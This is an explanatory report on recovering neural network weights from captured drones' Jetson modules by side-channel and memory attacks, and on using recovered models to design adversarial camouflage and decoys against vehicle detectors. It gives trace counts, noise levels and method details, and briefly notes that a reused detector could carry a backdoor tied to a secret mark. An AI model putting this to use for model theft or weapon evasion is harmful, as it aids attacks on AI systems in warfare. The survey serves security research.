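In a toy case, a chip multiplies a secret weight by an input that the attacker knows. The signal rises with the number of 1s in the binary form of the result. The attacker runs the chip with the inputs 1 to 5 and makes one recording, or trace, of each run. For every candidate weight, the attacker calculates the five products and counts the 1s in the binary form of each.

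| Input | Measured signal | Count of 1s if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 21 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 41 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 19 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 31 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Correlation with the signal | | 0.27 | 0.997 | −0.13 |

The weight is 5. With the input 3, for example, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, and the signal is highest. Several candidate weights predict the same number of 1s for most inputs, so the weight is identified from the pattern across all five inputs rather than from any single trace.

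In the toy case, the method cannot distinguish a weight of 5 from a weight of 10, however many traces the attacker records. Doubling a number in binary only adds a zero at the end, so the two weights give the same counts for every input. Attackers meet a milder form of this problem on real chips, with the first weight of each sum. Qaiss and colleagues compared the correct first weight with the most similar candidate that differed by a power of two. In at least 98 per cent of cases, the counts for the two differed by 0 or 1.

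A real signal is also much noisier than the one in the table, and how much noisier depends on the chip. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) attacked a simple microcontroller that does one multiplication at a time. They recovered all 32 bits of a weight in 99 per cent of trials with 171 traces. They had first recorded 50,000 traces with known weights, on the same board, to learn what the chip's signal looks like. They recovered only the first weight of the first layer in a network with 19 neurons.

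A Jetson's graphics processor, which runs the detector, is a much harder target because it does hundreds of multiplications at once. The signal from the one the attacker wants to measure is mixed with the rest.

### Why an error can spread

A network layer multiplies many inputs by many weights and adds up the products. The chip can't do this in one step, so it keeps a running total, the partial sum:

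zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ · xᵢ + zᵢ, with z₀ = 0

Here wᵢ is a weight, xᵢ is its input, and zᵢ is the running total. The attacker predicts the signal from each new total. For each weight, this requires the previous total, which they calculate from the weights they have already recovered.

Suppose the first two weights are 5 and 6 and the inputs are 3 and 2. The total is 15 after the first step and 27 after the second. An attacker who wrongly chose 3 for the first weight would start the second step from 9 instead of 15. The correct second weight, 6, would then give a total of 21, while an incorrect weight of 9 would give the true total of 27. The first mistake therefore makes a second one more likely, at least for this pair of inputs.

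The same dependence exists between layers. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, which the attacker has to calculate from the recovered first layer. In principle, an early mistake could corrupt everything recovered after it.

Qaiss and colleagues found that small errors often disappear. They changed one weight in a layer by the smallest possible amount and tracked the totals that followed. Within a few steps, more than 80 per cent of the totals matched the correct ones because the chip's rounding had removed the difference. Many networks also replace negative numbers with zero between layers, which removes any error in those numbers. Larger errors pose a greater risk to the attack, which still has to proceed in order, one weight and one layer at a time.

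### Identifying the network

These attacks on weights require the attacker to know the model's architecture, because it determines which numbers the chip adds and in which order. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could learn the architecture from a Jetson Nano, an older and weaker relative of the Orin modules. They chose 15 well-known image-recognition networks, with between 2.5 million and 43.3 million weights. They recorded the chip's emissions as it ran several versions of each network with different random weights, then trained a small neural network to tell the recordings apart.

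The method identified the right architecture 99 per cent of the time from a single trace. Many of the differences between traces were visible by eye. For example, three networks of one family gave nearly the same pattern but took different lengths of time. Changing the weights barely altered the trace, so the method identifies the type of network but reveals nothing about its training.

The researchers worked under favourable conditions, using the same board for training and testing and setting its graphics processor to 76 MHz, when its maximum is 920 MHz. Examiners with a locked drone can't choose the clock speed. The method also fails on any network the attacker hasn't already recorded.

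This last limit may not matter much for a drone that uses a public detector. The YOLO families come in a few published sizes, and examiners could buy a Jetson of the same type, run each size on it and compare the recordings. A builder could avoid this by designing their own network, but that takes expertise and time, and Horváth and colleagues thought a persistent attacker could still identify the network layer by layer.

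A second source of information is the traffic between a processor and its memory. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, observed which memory addresses an Nvidia graphics processor read and wrote, and when. They didn't need the data itself, so the method would work even if the memory was encrypted. About 30 per cent of the processor's operations looked too much alike to identify individually. The researchers therefore adapted a speech recognition technique that works out an unclear word from the words around it, and used it to identify unclear layers from the layers around them.

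Knowing the architecture helped the researchers deceive the network. Images altered to make it give one particular wrong answer succeeded in 75.9 per cent of cases, compared with 14.6 to 25.5 per cent without that knowledge. Against a drone that runs a public detector, the gain would be smaller, since a defender would probably have guessed the architecture anyway.

Hu and colleagues used a computer with a separate graphics card and also observed the connection between the card and the main processor. A Jetson has both processors on one chip, so an attacker would not be able to observe part of that traffic. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of such attacks, describes a study of custom accelerators in which researchers recovered weights as well as architecture from memory traffic, again with the data encrypted.

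Another attack in this group is poorly suited to captured drones. *MERCURY* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2023) recovered network architectures from an open Nvidia accelerator design running on an FPGA, with an error rate below 1 per cent. The attack needed only one run of the target network, but the researchers measured that run with a circuit they had placed on the same FPGA. An attacker could do this in a data centre where customers share chips. Examiners who could add a circuit to a drone's FPGA would already control its configuration and would have easier ways to learn what it does.

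### BarraCUDA

The attack on hardware most like that in the captured drones is *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023), which targeted a Jetson Nano and a Jetson Orin Nano. The Orin Nano belongs to the family that Ukrainian examiners found in the Shahed MS. The researchers placed a probe close to each board, recorded the emissions while a network ran, and compared them with predictions based on the partial sums. They ran a variant of EfficientNet-B0, a public image-recognition network with about 5.3 million weights.

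| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Values recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The traces need aligning because the chip doesn't do each operation at exactly the same moment in every run.

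The collection times in the table are less of an obstacle than they appear, because the attacker can reuse the same traces for many weights. At six minutes of computing each, the 2.4 million weights of the smallest YOLO26 detector would take one graphics processor about 27 years, or a thousand working in parallel about ten days. Horvath and colleagues wrote that a full extraction exceeded their own computing resources but not those of a well-funded company or state.

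That estimate assumes that the later layers are as easy as the first two, but the Orin results gave reason to doubt this. With 8-bit weights, the chip adds four products at once. In the first layer of the test network, only one of the four contained a weight that mattered, so the attacker had at most 256 candidates to try. In later layers all four matter, and the number of combinations rises to about 4.3 billion. An attacker could reduce this number by finding images for which three of the four inputs are zero. The researchers did this for a separate one-layer network, but said it remained to be seen whether the method works deep inside a larger one.

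They also made several assumptions about the attacker's access:

- The attacker has the running device, can open it and can put a probe near the chip. The researchers removed the heat sinks and cooled the boards with a fan.
- The attacker has a second, identical device on which to learn how the weights affect the signal.
- The attacker knows the architecture.
- The attacker knows every picture that the network processes and, for 8-bit weights, can choose the pictures.

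The second assumption is easy to meet for a Jetson, since anyone can buy one. The others are harder to meet with a wreck.

The biggest difference from a real case was that the network's weights were random numbers, whereas a drone's detector contains trained ones. According to Qaiss and colleagues, the researchers also used the true values of the earlier weights when they tested each new one, so a mistake could not affect the next step.

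Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidance on preventing physical access. Like AMD's advice about its FPGAs, this doesn't help a weapon that lands in enemy territory. Horvath and colleagues suggest shielding or added noise to make the signal harder to read. They also discuss changing the calculation itself. A program could shuffle the order of the multiplications or mix random numbers into them, so that the signal no longer matches the attacker's predictions. Both changes slow the network down. A builder might accept that for a slow drone with a powerful module, but probably not for a fast one that sees its target for only a few seconds.

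### Newer measurements on the Orin Nano

Nvidia's newer chips contain Tensor Cores, units built for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a network's computation. BarraCUDA attacked programs that use the older general-purpose units. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano, a setup closer to how developers normally run detectors.

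The researchers improved the method in two ways. Their new predictions cover a whole group of 32 threads, which is how the processor handles its work, while the older ones covered a single thread. They also combined several results from each run of the network, which reduces the number of traces needed. They could do this because an image-recognition network applies the same weight at many places in a picture, so each run contains several results that depend on that weight.

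The target was much smaller than a detector, with two layers that each had 32 small grids of 8-bit weights. Qaiss and colleagues note that this attack also assumed that the earlier weights were known.

In an exploratory test, the researchers also picked up emissions from a desktop graphics card 100 centimetres away, through glass, while it ran a language model. This is relevant to data centres, where an attacker may be unable to touch the machine, but it adds little for a captured drone, since examiners can put a probe right next to the chip.

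Horvath and colleagues note in *Kraken* that many developers adapt a public model by changing only a small part of its weights, so an attacker has to extract only that part. The same may be true of drones. If a drone's builder kept the early layers of a public detector unchanged, examiners would know those layers exactly and could begin their attack in the middle of the network, without errors from earlier steps. They would still have to recover the late layers, which are the hardest.

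### A simulated attacker with perfect measurements

Qaiss and colleagues asked whether the method could recover a complete network even with perfect measurements. Their team included three of the researchers who had made the BarraCUDA attack work. They simulated in software an attacker who knew the network's architecture and saw, without any noise, the exact quantity that the method tries to measure. The simulation used trained networks and let the attacker's mistakes carry over from one weight to the next.

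With perfect measurements, an attacker can recover the key of AES, the most common encryption standard, from fewer than ten traces, but recovering the networks' weights took far more.

| Network | Layers to recover | Weights | Traces for a copy as accurate as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | More than 200,000 |

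The number of layers mattered much more than the number of weights. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are about the same size, but ResNet-18 has almost twice as many layers, and the attack on it failed even with ten times as many traces. That attempt took about 2,400 hours of graphics-processor time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

Approximately recovering the second layer of VGG-11 took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the number kept doubling, ten further layers would multiply it by about a thousand. The real increase won't be that regular, but a YOLO detector typically has several dozen layers, so the trend is unfavorable to an attacker. It also contradicts the expectation in *BarraCUDA* that deeper layers would need no more traces than the first ones.

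The table shows what an approximate copy requires; an exact copy takes far more. For the small classifier, 5,000 perfect traces were enough to make a copy that classified pictures as accurately as the original, but even 150,000 left some weights wrong. The approximate copy tolerates small errors in its weights for the same reasons that errors tend to die out during the attack. It would work nearly as well as the original for designing ways to deceive the model.

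An approximate copy can also contain a large error that is easy to repair. The accuracy of the copied classifier fell sharply with 6,000 and 7,000 traces because the attack had reversed the sign of all the final weights for one category, so the copy consistently got that category wrong. A few labelled pictures were enough to identify the category, and reversing the signs again largely restored the accuracy.

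### Rounding and repetitive data

Qaiss and colleagues give two reasons why networks are harder to attack than ciphers. The first is that a chip rounds the numbers it adds. The networks in their simulation used 16-bit numbers, which hold only about three significant digits, so the rounding gets coarser as the running total grows. Neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2, but about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16.

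Suppose the total is 8, the next input is 1, and the attacker has to decide between a weight of 0.5 and its nearest neighbour, about 0.5005. The exact totals would be 8.5 and 8.5005, but the chip can't store 8.5005, so it rounds it to 8.5. Both weights then produce the same signal, and better equipment wouldn't help. The attacker needs a different input for which the two totals round differently.

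Inputs that give different results for the correct weight and its neighbour become rare as the sum grows. About a quarter of inputs gave the same result for both at the first weight in a sum, about half did at the second, and nearly all did late in a long sum.

Ciphers don't have this problem because they use whole-number and bit operations without rounding, and are designed so that changing one bit of the key quickly alters many bits of the result. In a neural network, a small change in a weight usually changes the output only slightly or not at all, which helps the network recognise objects but makes the attack harder.

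The other reason is that the data becomes more uniform deeper in the network. A classifier reduces thousands of different pictures of a lorry to the single answer "lorry", so its later layers discard most of the differences between them. Correlation needs those differences; in the toy case, five runs with the same input would have given five equal signals and no way to choose between the candidates.

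The simulated attack did worst with random pixels and best with ordinary photographs of the kind the network had learned to classify. Examiners of a military detector would therefore want aerial photographs of vehicles, and both sides in Ukraine have plenty of them.

Attackers can also choose which part of the image to analyze. An image-recognition layer applies the same small grid of weights across the whole image, and the inputs vary much more at some positions than at others. The attack on VGG-11 failed, even with 40,000 traces, when the researchers always used the same position, but it succeeded when they chose the position with the most varied inputs for each weight.

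Training also explains why earlier experiments with random weights were misleading. In one untrained version of the small classifier, the numbers grew until they exceeded what the format can store. In another, they shrank towards zero. In both, the numbers in the deeper layers soon stopped varying, and every weight recovered there was wrong. The attack got much further on the trained version. Random weights therefore made the deep layers look harder to attack than they are, but made the first layer look easier when the noise was realistic.

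### Adding realistic noise

The researchers then added random noise to their perfect measurements. In these 16-bit networks, the quantity the attacker tries to measure lies between 0 and 16. With noise of about 4 on this scale, making a working copy of the small classifier took roughly 200,000 traces, and with noise of 8 it took 400,000. With noise of 16, even 800,000 traces weren't enough.

To estimate how noisy a real Jetson is, they simulated the BarraCUDA experiment and raised the noise until their success rate was consistent with the published results, which gave a noise level of 850. When the weights were random and the attacker was given the true earlier values, the attack recovered about 86 per cent of the weights in the first layer and 76 per cent in the second from 12.24 million traces.

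Qaiss and colleagues then repeated the simulation under fairer conditions, with a trained EfficientNet-B0, suitable pictures and no help with the earlier values. The same number of traces recovered 33.9 per cent of the 864 weights in the first layer and 1.74 per cent of those in the second. They conclude that recovering even the first layer takes more than ten million traces at realistic noise levels, and that a complete copy would require new techniques as well as better equipment.

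The noise figure is an estimate from one set of experiments, inferred because the published data didn't allow a direct calculation. A state laboratory with better probes might get a cleaner signal. But with 800,000 traces, the attack on the small classifier failed even at a noise level of 16, about one-fiftieth of the estimate, so the improvement would have to be large.

The simulation used only one position in the picture for each weight. Combining several results from each run, as in *Kraken*, might help more.

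The study covers only networks with 16-bit numbers, which limits its relevance to drones because edge modules often run detectors with 8-bit whole numbers. These are faster, and their partial sums don't suffer from the same rounding. The researchers say such models may be easier to attack but didn't test this. In BarraCUDA, recovering 8-bit weights on the Orin took fewer traces, but in deeper layers the attacker has to separate four of them at once.

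### Attacks on working memory

The module's working memory holds all the weights while the detector runs, so an attacker who can read that memory doesn't need to infer anything. *Tessera* (2026), a proposal for protecting models on edge chips whose processor and AI accelerator share one memory, lists two physical ways to get the weights. In a cold-boot attack, the attacker cuts the power and then freezes the memory chips. This type of memory loses its contents gradually, and more slowly when cold, which leaves time to read them. Alternatively, the attacker can tap the connection between the memory and the processor while both are working.

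In 2021, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues used a cold-boot attack to recover a model from a commercial edge device. The full title of their paper, *Deep-Freeze*, describes the recovery as "high fidelity". *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), a paper about protecting Google's small Edge TPU accelerators against side-channel attacks, cites this work.

For a captured drone, memory attacks have big advantages over correlation analysis. The module has to start and load its detector, which a Jetson will do by itself even with an encrypted disk. Examiners don't need chosen pictures or millions of runs, and they recover the actual weights, apart from any bits that faded. The hardware work is delicate, however, because the memory chips on a Jetson module are soldered in place, and a mistake may destroy the only working specimen.

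Memory encryption is the obvious defence. *Tessera* describes a design that stores the weights in shared memory only in encrypted form and sends the key directly from a protected part of the chip to the accelerator, bypassing that memory. The accelerator still has to decrypt the weights in its own internal memory, so the design also has to stop other programs from reading them there.

Nvidia lists memory encryption for the Orin, but nothing published about the captured drones indicates whether their builders used it. The small Raspberry Pi-type boards in other Russian drones generally lack it. If the storage on those boards was encrypted, a memory attack would be a feasible way to recover the model, though it would have been unnecessary for the Molniya modules.

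### What a crashed drone would have to offer

The laboratory studies started with working boards, stable power and software that the researchers controlled. An examiner with a wreck needs the processor, memory and storage all to have survived, along with any other parts the program requires. A broken circuit may not matter if a technician can bypass it, but a cracked processor ends the attempt.

The examiner also has to feed the network pictures and know exactly what it receives. Showing the camera a screen isn't precise enough, because the lens and sensor alter the picture in ways that are hard to calculate. It would be better to replace the camera with a device that sends prepared images in the same format. This should be possible for the V2U, since its Sony sensor is a common product. The program may still crop, resize or brighten each picture before the detector gets it, and because the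 files are encrypted, the examiner would have to work out these steps without reading the code.

The program may also not run the detector on a workbench. If the detector starts only near the target, the examiner has to simulate a flight, with plausible signals from the flight controller and pictures that match the stored terrain images. An examiner who can't read the storage doesn't know which terrain those images show.

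Collecting traces from a captured drone could also take longer. If BarraCUDA's ten days on the Jetson Nano yielded the full 20 million traces, the researchers collected about 23 a second. They could run the network as fast as the hardware allowed. An examiner who can't install software depends on the drone's own program, and if it processes six pictures a second, collecting the same number of traces would take about 39 days. The board would have to survive a crash and then run all that time without its heat sink. Other tasks, such as navigation and video transmission, could add noise to the measurements.

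Several intact drones of one type would help, because they normally carry the same detector and examiners could collect traces from all of them at once. Small differences between boards might make the recordings harder to combine, however. With the two largely intact AI-guided drones that Ukrainian officials showed reporters, examiners could have halved the collection time at best.

Examiners will therefore try other methods first. The Lancet's Jetson TX2 has a published flaw that lets an attacker bypass secure boot in hours, so weeks of measurement would be pointless. For an Orin without a known flaw, reading the working memory is more promising. Correlation analysis might at least confirm which public network the drone uses, with a few traces instead of millions.

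An examiner who can feed images to the drone on a test bench has black-box access to its detector. If the examiner can tell what the program has detected, for example from a steering correction sent to the flight controller, they can test a decoy or paint scheme on the real detector without knowing the model's weights.

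## What a recovered model adds to attacks on a detector

Extracting the weights from a protected module can take a laboratory weeks or months, which is worthwhile only if they let an army do something it couldn't do otherwise. An army that holds the enemy's model can calculate a disguise instead of guessing at one, but experiments on vehicle detectors published in 2026 only partly support the usual assumption that the weights meet this test. The weights usually made a deception stronger, but attackers with only a surrogate model did better than one might expect, and distance and viewing angle weakened even the best-informed attacks.

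### The same detector attacked with and without its weights

An attacker without the weights calculates the disguise on a surrogate model and hopes it also works on the real detector. The review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) describes the first physical vehicle camouflage against neural networks, which researchers designed without the weights. They trained a second network to predict how a detector would score a painted vehicle, then searched for the pattern with the lowest predicted score.

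The most useful comparison is in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which had funding and co-authors from the US Army Research Laboratory. The researchers trained an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs so that the vehicles resembled their surroundings and a chosen detector gave them low scores. They used two sets of photographs. LINZ shows New Zealand from directly above at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, so a 4.5-metre car is 36 pixels long, and COCO contains ordinary pictures. They attacked Faster R-CNN and ViTDet, two detectors with quite different designs.

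The table gives each detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses vehicles or raises false alarms.

| Detector attacked | Photographs | No camouflage | Camouflage made with its weights | Camouflage made on the other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | LINZ (aerial) | 98.3 | 22.9 | 11.4 |
| ViTDet | LINZ (aerial) | 97.8 | 12.4 | 33.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 85.6 | 15.8 | 38.5 |
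| ViTDet | COCO | 91.4 | 15.9 | 40.0 |

In three of the four cases, camouflage made with the detector's own weights did more damage, but camouflage made on the surrogate still did between two-thirds and three-quarters as much. In the fourth, Faster R-CNN on aerial pictures, the camouflage made on the surrogate worked better. The camouflage also lowered the aerial scores of YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, whose weights were never used, from above 95 to between 19 and 39.

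The attack method mattered more than access to the weights. Even with full access to Faster R-CNN, four earlier techniques that add noise or a patch to the vehicle left the detector's aerial score between 83.5 and 98.0. This isn't surprising, because repainting the whole vehicle gives the attacker much more surface to work with. An army with the weights and a poor method could therefore do worse than one with a surrogate model and a good method.

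These results probably overstate how well both kinds of attacker would do. The camouflage existed only in edited pictures, and the generator could give each vehicle different colours in each photograph. The surrogates also seem to have been trained on the same pictures as their targets, whereas an army wouldn't have the enemy's training data. In the only physical test, the researchers projected the camouflage onto small 3D-printed models and photographed them with a smartphone. The detector's confidence clearly dropped, but the test targeted only one detector and didn't compare the two kinds of attack.

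A stricter simulation found a smaller effect. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) used the weights of one detector, RetinaNet, to design a 2-metre square decal for a vehicle's roof, with only colours that a real printer could reproduce. The decal made RetinaNet miss 5.1 per cent of the vehicles it had previously found, compared with 3.4 per cent for an ordinary decal of the same size, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. On three detectors whose weights it hadn't used, the difference was between 0.4 and 1.8 points. Knowing the weights gave no clear advantage, but the decal had so little effect on any detector that the test could hardly have shown one.

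The decals worked better on segmentation models, which label each pixel instead of drawing boxes, and there having the model's weights helped. Against one such model, a decal made with its weights beat the ordinary decal by 15.2 points, while a decal made on a sister model beat it by 6.0. Against the sister model, the margins were 5.6 points for a decal made with its own weights and 3.2 for one made on the first model. These results came from single runs.

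The first attempt on the sister model had succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time because the calculation went wrong, and a changed procedure fixed it. An army that stopped after the first attempt might have concluded that the enemy's model was immune, so the weights are less useful to a team without the skill to exploit them.

Part of a deception's effect may also need no model. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested attackers who had full knowledge of a YOLOv3 detector trained on cars seen from above. In simulation, a calculated patch on the roof cut the detector's score from 56 to 6, and a random patch in the same place cut it to 20. Covering the roof with almost any busy pattern thus produced about 72 per cent of the loss, and the rest came from knowing the weights.

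### Why a deception loses force on another model

Two detectors can agree on every undisguised vehicle and still rely on different evidence. Suppose detector A gives a weight of 0.7 to the windscreen and 0.2 to the vehicle's outline, while detector B does the reverse. Both score an undisguised car at 0.9. An attacker who knows only A will hide only the windscreen, which lowers A's score to 0.2. B's score is still 0.7, so it detects the car at a threshold of 0.5.

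An attacker who had both detectors could use the same effort to hide half of each feature. Both scores would fall to 0.45, so both detectors would miss the car. This disguise would be weaker against A than the specialised one, but it would have a better chance against a third detector that nobody has captured.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, tested this idea in CARLA, a driving simulator. Camouflage made using a single detector kept some of its effect against that detector and similar ones but lost most of it against dissimilar ones. The researchers therefore compared the paint changes that would best fool each candidate detector and trained the camouflage on four detectors for which these changes differed strongly. Adding the changes together works poorly, since fooling one detector may require a lighter door and fooling another a darker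 one. Their method adjusts the conflicting changes so that they don't cancel out.

In *SwitchPatch* (2025), attacks also transferred better between detectors of the same family. Attacks made on YOLOv3 or YOLOv5 succeeded on the other in 47 to 50 per cent of attempts in one setting, compared with 26 to 31 per cent on EfficientDet, which belongs to a different family.

The size of the surrogate also matters. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) made 280 patches to hide people from 28 detectors and tested every patch on every detector, but only in edited pictures. Patches made on large models generally worked better on other detectors than patches made on small ones. Against one family, YOLO-NAS, patches made on most other models worked better than patches made on YOLO-NAS models.

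A cheap drone probably runs a small detector, while defenders can design their deceptions on a large model in an office, which weakens the case for recovering the drone's weights. Those weights should usually give the strongest deception against that drone, but a pattern designed only on its small model may work poorly against the next one.

### What distance, angle and light remove

Knowing the weights doesn't change what the camera can see. Shrestha and colleagues put a camera with 1,280 by 720 pixels and a wide lens over a simulated city. The table shows how often their decal worked against a segmentation model whose weights they had, when the camera was almost directly overhead. The widths in the table are calculated from the camera's focal length.

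| Height of the camera | Width of the 2-metre decal in the picture | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 75 to 47 pixels | 69% |
| 30 to 40 m | 47 to 36 pixels | 18% |
| 40 to 50 m | 36 to 28 pixels | 7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 28 to 23 pixels | 4% |

Each row is based on only 55 to 68 pictures of three vehicles, but the trend is steep. A V2U flying at 60 km/h covers the last 30 metres in under two seconds, and it has presumably chosen its target by the time it is that close. A longer lens would let the decal work from further away, but it would also let the drone recognise the vehicle earlier. If a detector first recognises a 5-metre vehicle when it is 20 pixels long, a 2-metre decal on its roof is then only 8 pixels wide, too few to show much of a pattern.

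The angle matters as much as the distance. Across all heights, the decal succeeded in 29 per cent of cases when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, in 4 per cent at 40 to 50 degrees and never beyond 60 degrees. An attack drone on a shallow approach would view the roof at angles where the decal never worked. Light made less difference, with a success rate of 17 per cent in the morning and 11 to 12 per cent at midday and in the evening.

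The success rate fell most when a single decal had to work for every vehicle, height and position. Shrestha and colleagues calculated a separate printable decal for each of 24 of the simulated pictures, and all 24 succeeded. The single decal succeeded in 42 per cent of the same pictures. Full knowledge of the model therefore lets an attacker defeat it reliably in a picture known in advance, but a drone takes a stream of pictures that the attacker cannot predict.

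Tests with printed patterns are fewer and harder to interpret. Shrestha and colleagues put their decal on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from scaled distances, indoors and on a driveway. In 21 pairs of pictures within the simulated range of heights, the decal never hid the vehicle from the detector. But 21 pairs are too few to rule out a true success rate of up to 13 per cent, and the test is weak evidence of how the decal would work on a full-size vehicle seen from the air.

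Woo and Lee report better results outdoors with real cars, filmed from about 40 metres above a street and about 60 metres above a car park. An A0 printed sheet on the roof cut the detector's average score for the car to between 20 and 75 per cent of normal. The caption to their table of printed results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the recordings may be older than the paper. Strips on the ground around the car had reduced the scores most in simulation, but in the street they did worse than the roof sheet, perhaps because small errors in placing them matter more.

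Many other tests described as physical are very different from a drone's view. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) used 4,032 photographs of 1:12 model cars in sunlight, shadow and darkness, at stated distances of 5 and 10 centimetres, equivalent to 0.6 and 1.2 metres from a full-size car. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) used a 1:24 model. Its new camouflage was the best of those tested, but the detector Faster R-CNN still had an average precision of 0.529 out of 1. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that patterns that are easier to apply to a real vehicle are less effective, although changing the vehicle's shape as well could make up the difference.

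These patterns are unlikely to work on a thermal camera. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) deals with detectors that combine visible and infrared images, so a disguise has to work in both.

### Uses that need less than the weights

The class list shows a defender which objects to hide and which to imitate. If a detector labels propane tanks, the owner of a petrol station can cover the real ones, as people in Zaporizhzhia have done with plastic sheets, and the army can set up empty cylinders some distance away. The decoys have to be close enough to the programmed destination for the drone to see them. Objects missing from the list are not necessarily safe, because a detector with a class for trucks but none for buses may well label a bus as a truck.

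The list also helps engineers build a surrogate, because they know which objects to photograph and label for it to at least learn the same task. Knowing the training software may help too. All the detectors that Bayer and colleagues tested seemed sensitive to plain mid-grey squares, and they suspect this is because developers commonly fill the gaps between training pictures with that shade. If they are right, anyone who knows which public software the enemy used could look for such weaknesses without a captured drone.

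Anyone who recovers the model's confidence threshold knows how far a disguise must lower a vehicle's score. In the successful examples Shrestha and colleagues show for RetinaNet, the decal lowered the score from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49. They counted a vehicle as lost when its score fell below 0.50, but a drone with a threshold of 0.25, the value in the Ultralytics demonstration, would still have detected all of these vehicles. The printed roof sheets could lower the score further. If an uncovered car scores 0.9, the average results Woo and Lee report would reduce that to about 0.18 at best, which is below 0.25, and about 0.67 at worst.

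A lower detection threshold makes decoys more effective and disguise less effective. A crude dummy that scores 0.35 would attract a drone with a threshold of 0.25 but not one with a threshold of 0.50. A defender who finds a low threshold should therefore spend more on dummies and less on paint. Light disguise becomes worthwhile when the threshold is high.

Defenders could put interceptor crews or guns at the places shown in recovered terrain images, or watch there for drones that emit no radio signals. But the images cover the route of a past flight, so they help only if later drones follow it.

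The camera's waveband matters for decoys as well as for paint. A painted plywood vehicle may deceive a daylight camera but needs a heater to deceive a thermal one. A heater alone might deceive a crude thermal detector but would be useless against a daylight one.

### Running the enemy's detector

A copied model may be more valuable for testing camouflage than for designing it. Its new owners can photograph their own positions from a drone and run the enemy's detector on the pictures. They can learn from what distance it recognises a vehicle under a net, whether it confuses a haystack with a truck, and how well it works at dusk. They don't need to compute adversarial patterns, and they need little expertise in attacking neural networks.

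A surrogate can't replace the real model for testing a disguise, because the same disguise can affect models very differently. Shrestha and colleagues made a printable decal using one segmentation model and tested it on five others trained on the same simulated city. Its gain over an ordinary decal ranged from 1.7 to 59.6 points. A commander who had tested a disguise only on a surrogate might expect strong protection and get almost none. A captured module that still runs could also be used for testing, but testing thousands of pictures is much easier with a copied file.

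An army could also install the model in its own weapons and save itself the work of labelling training images. The enemy trained the model to find that army's equipment, but this matters less in Ukraine than it might elsewhere, since both armies use Soviet-designed tanks and armoured vehicles, and fuel tanks look much the same everywhere. The army could also train the model further on its own pictures, or use it to generate draft labels for people to correct.

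Reusing a recovered detector is risky because its developer could have trained it to ignore anything that carries a secret mark, and the new owners would have trouble finding that weakness by looking at the weights. An army with plenty of its own drone footage would also gain little, since public models are free and already recognize everyday vehicles. Reuse makes most sense for a force that has drones but few labelled pictures.

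### How long the model stays useful

A recovered model helps only while drones carrying it, or a closely related model, keep flying. How often Russia retrains its detectors isn't public, so this example uses assumed figures. The builder puts a new version into all its drones every three months. The defenders copy version 1 on the day it first flies, and their countermeasure takes five months, the middle of the range that the researchers in Kyiv gave. By then version 2 has been flying for two months. Starting again with each new version doesn't help, because each countermeasure is ready two months after the version it targets has been replaced.

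The outcome depends heavily on these assumptions. If crews keep launching old stock for another three months, the defenders get one month of use from their work. If the defenders cut their own time from five months to one, they get two months of use out of every three. One month may be realistic for a printed pattern, but not for a new interceptor. Fang and colleagues' trained generator makes a picture in about seven seconds, though adapting it to a new detector takes further training. An army could fix blank panels to its vehicles in advance and change only the printed sheets.

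The usual reply is that a builder will probably keep the architecture, reuse most of the old pictures and continue training from the old weights, so the new version may share the old one's weaknesses. Some evidence supports this. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found that patches against pedestrian detectors carried over well between YOLO versions. Bayer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that deceptions transfer better the more training data two detectors share.

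However, a deception made on one model doesn't always carry over to another, even when the two share a family and training data. The decal that Shrestha and colleagues made on a small segmentation model beat the ordinary decal by 12.7 points on that model, but by only 1.7 points on a larger one from the same family that had trained on the same pictures. The larger model may simply be harder to deceive, but nobody tested this by attacking it with its own weights.

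Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a deception made for one version of a detector still works on the next. The test would be to retrain a detector on a few months of new pictures and show the old deception to both versions. An army that has captured two successive versions could make the same comparison in an afternoon.

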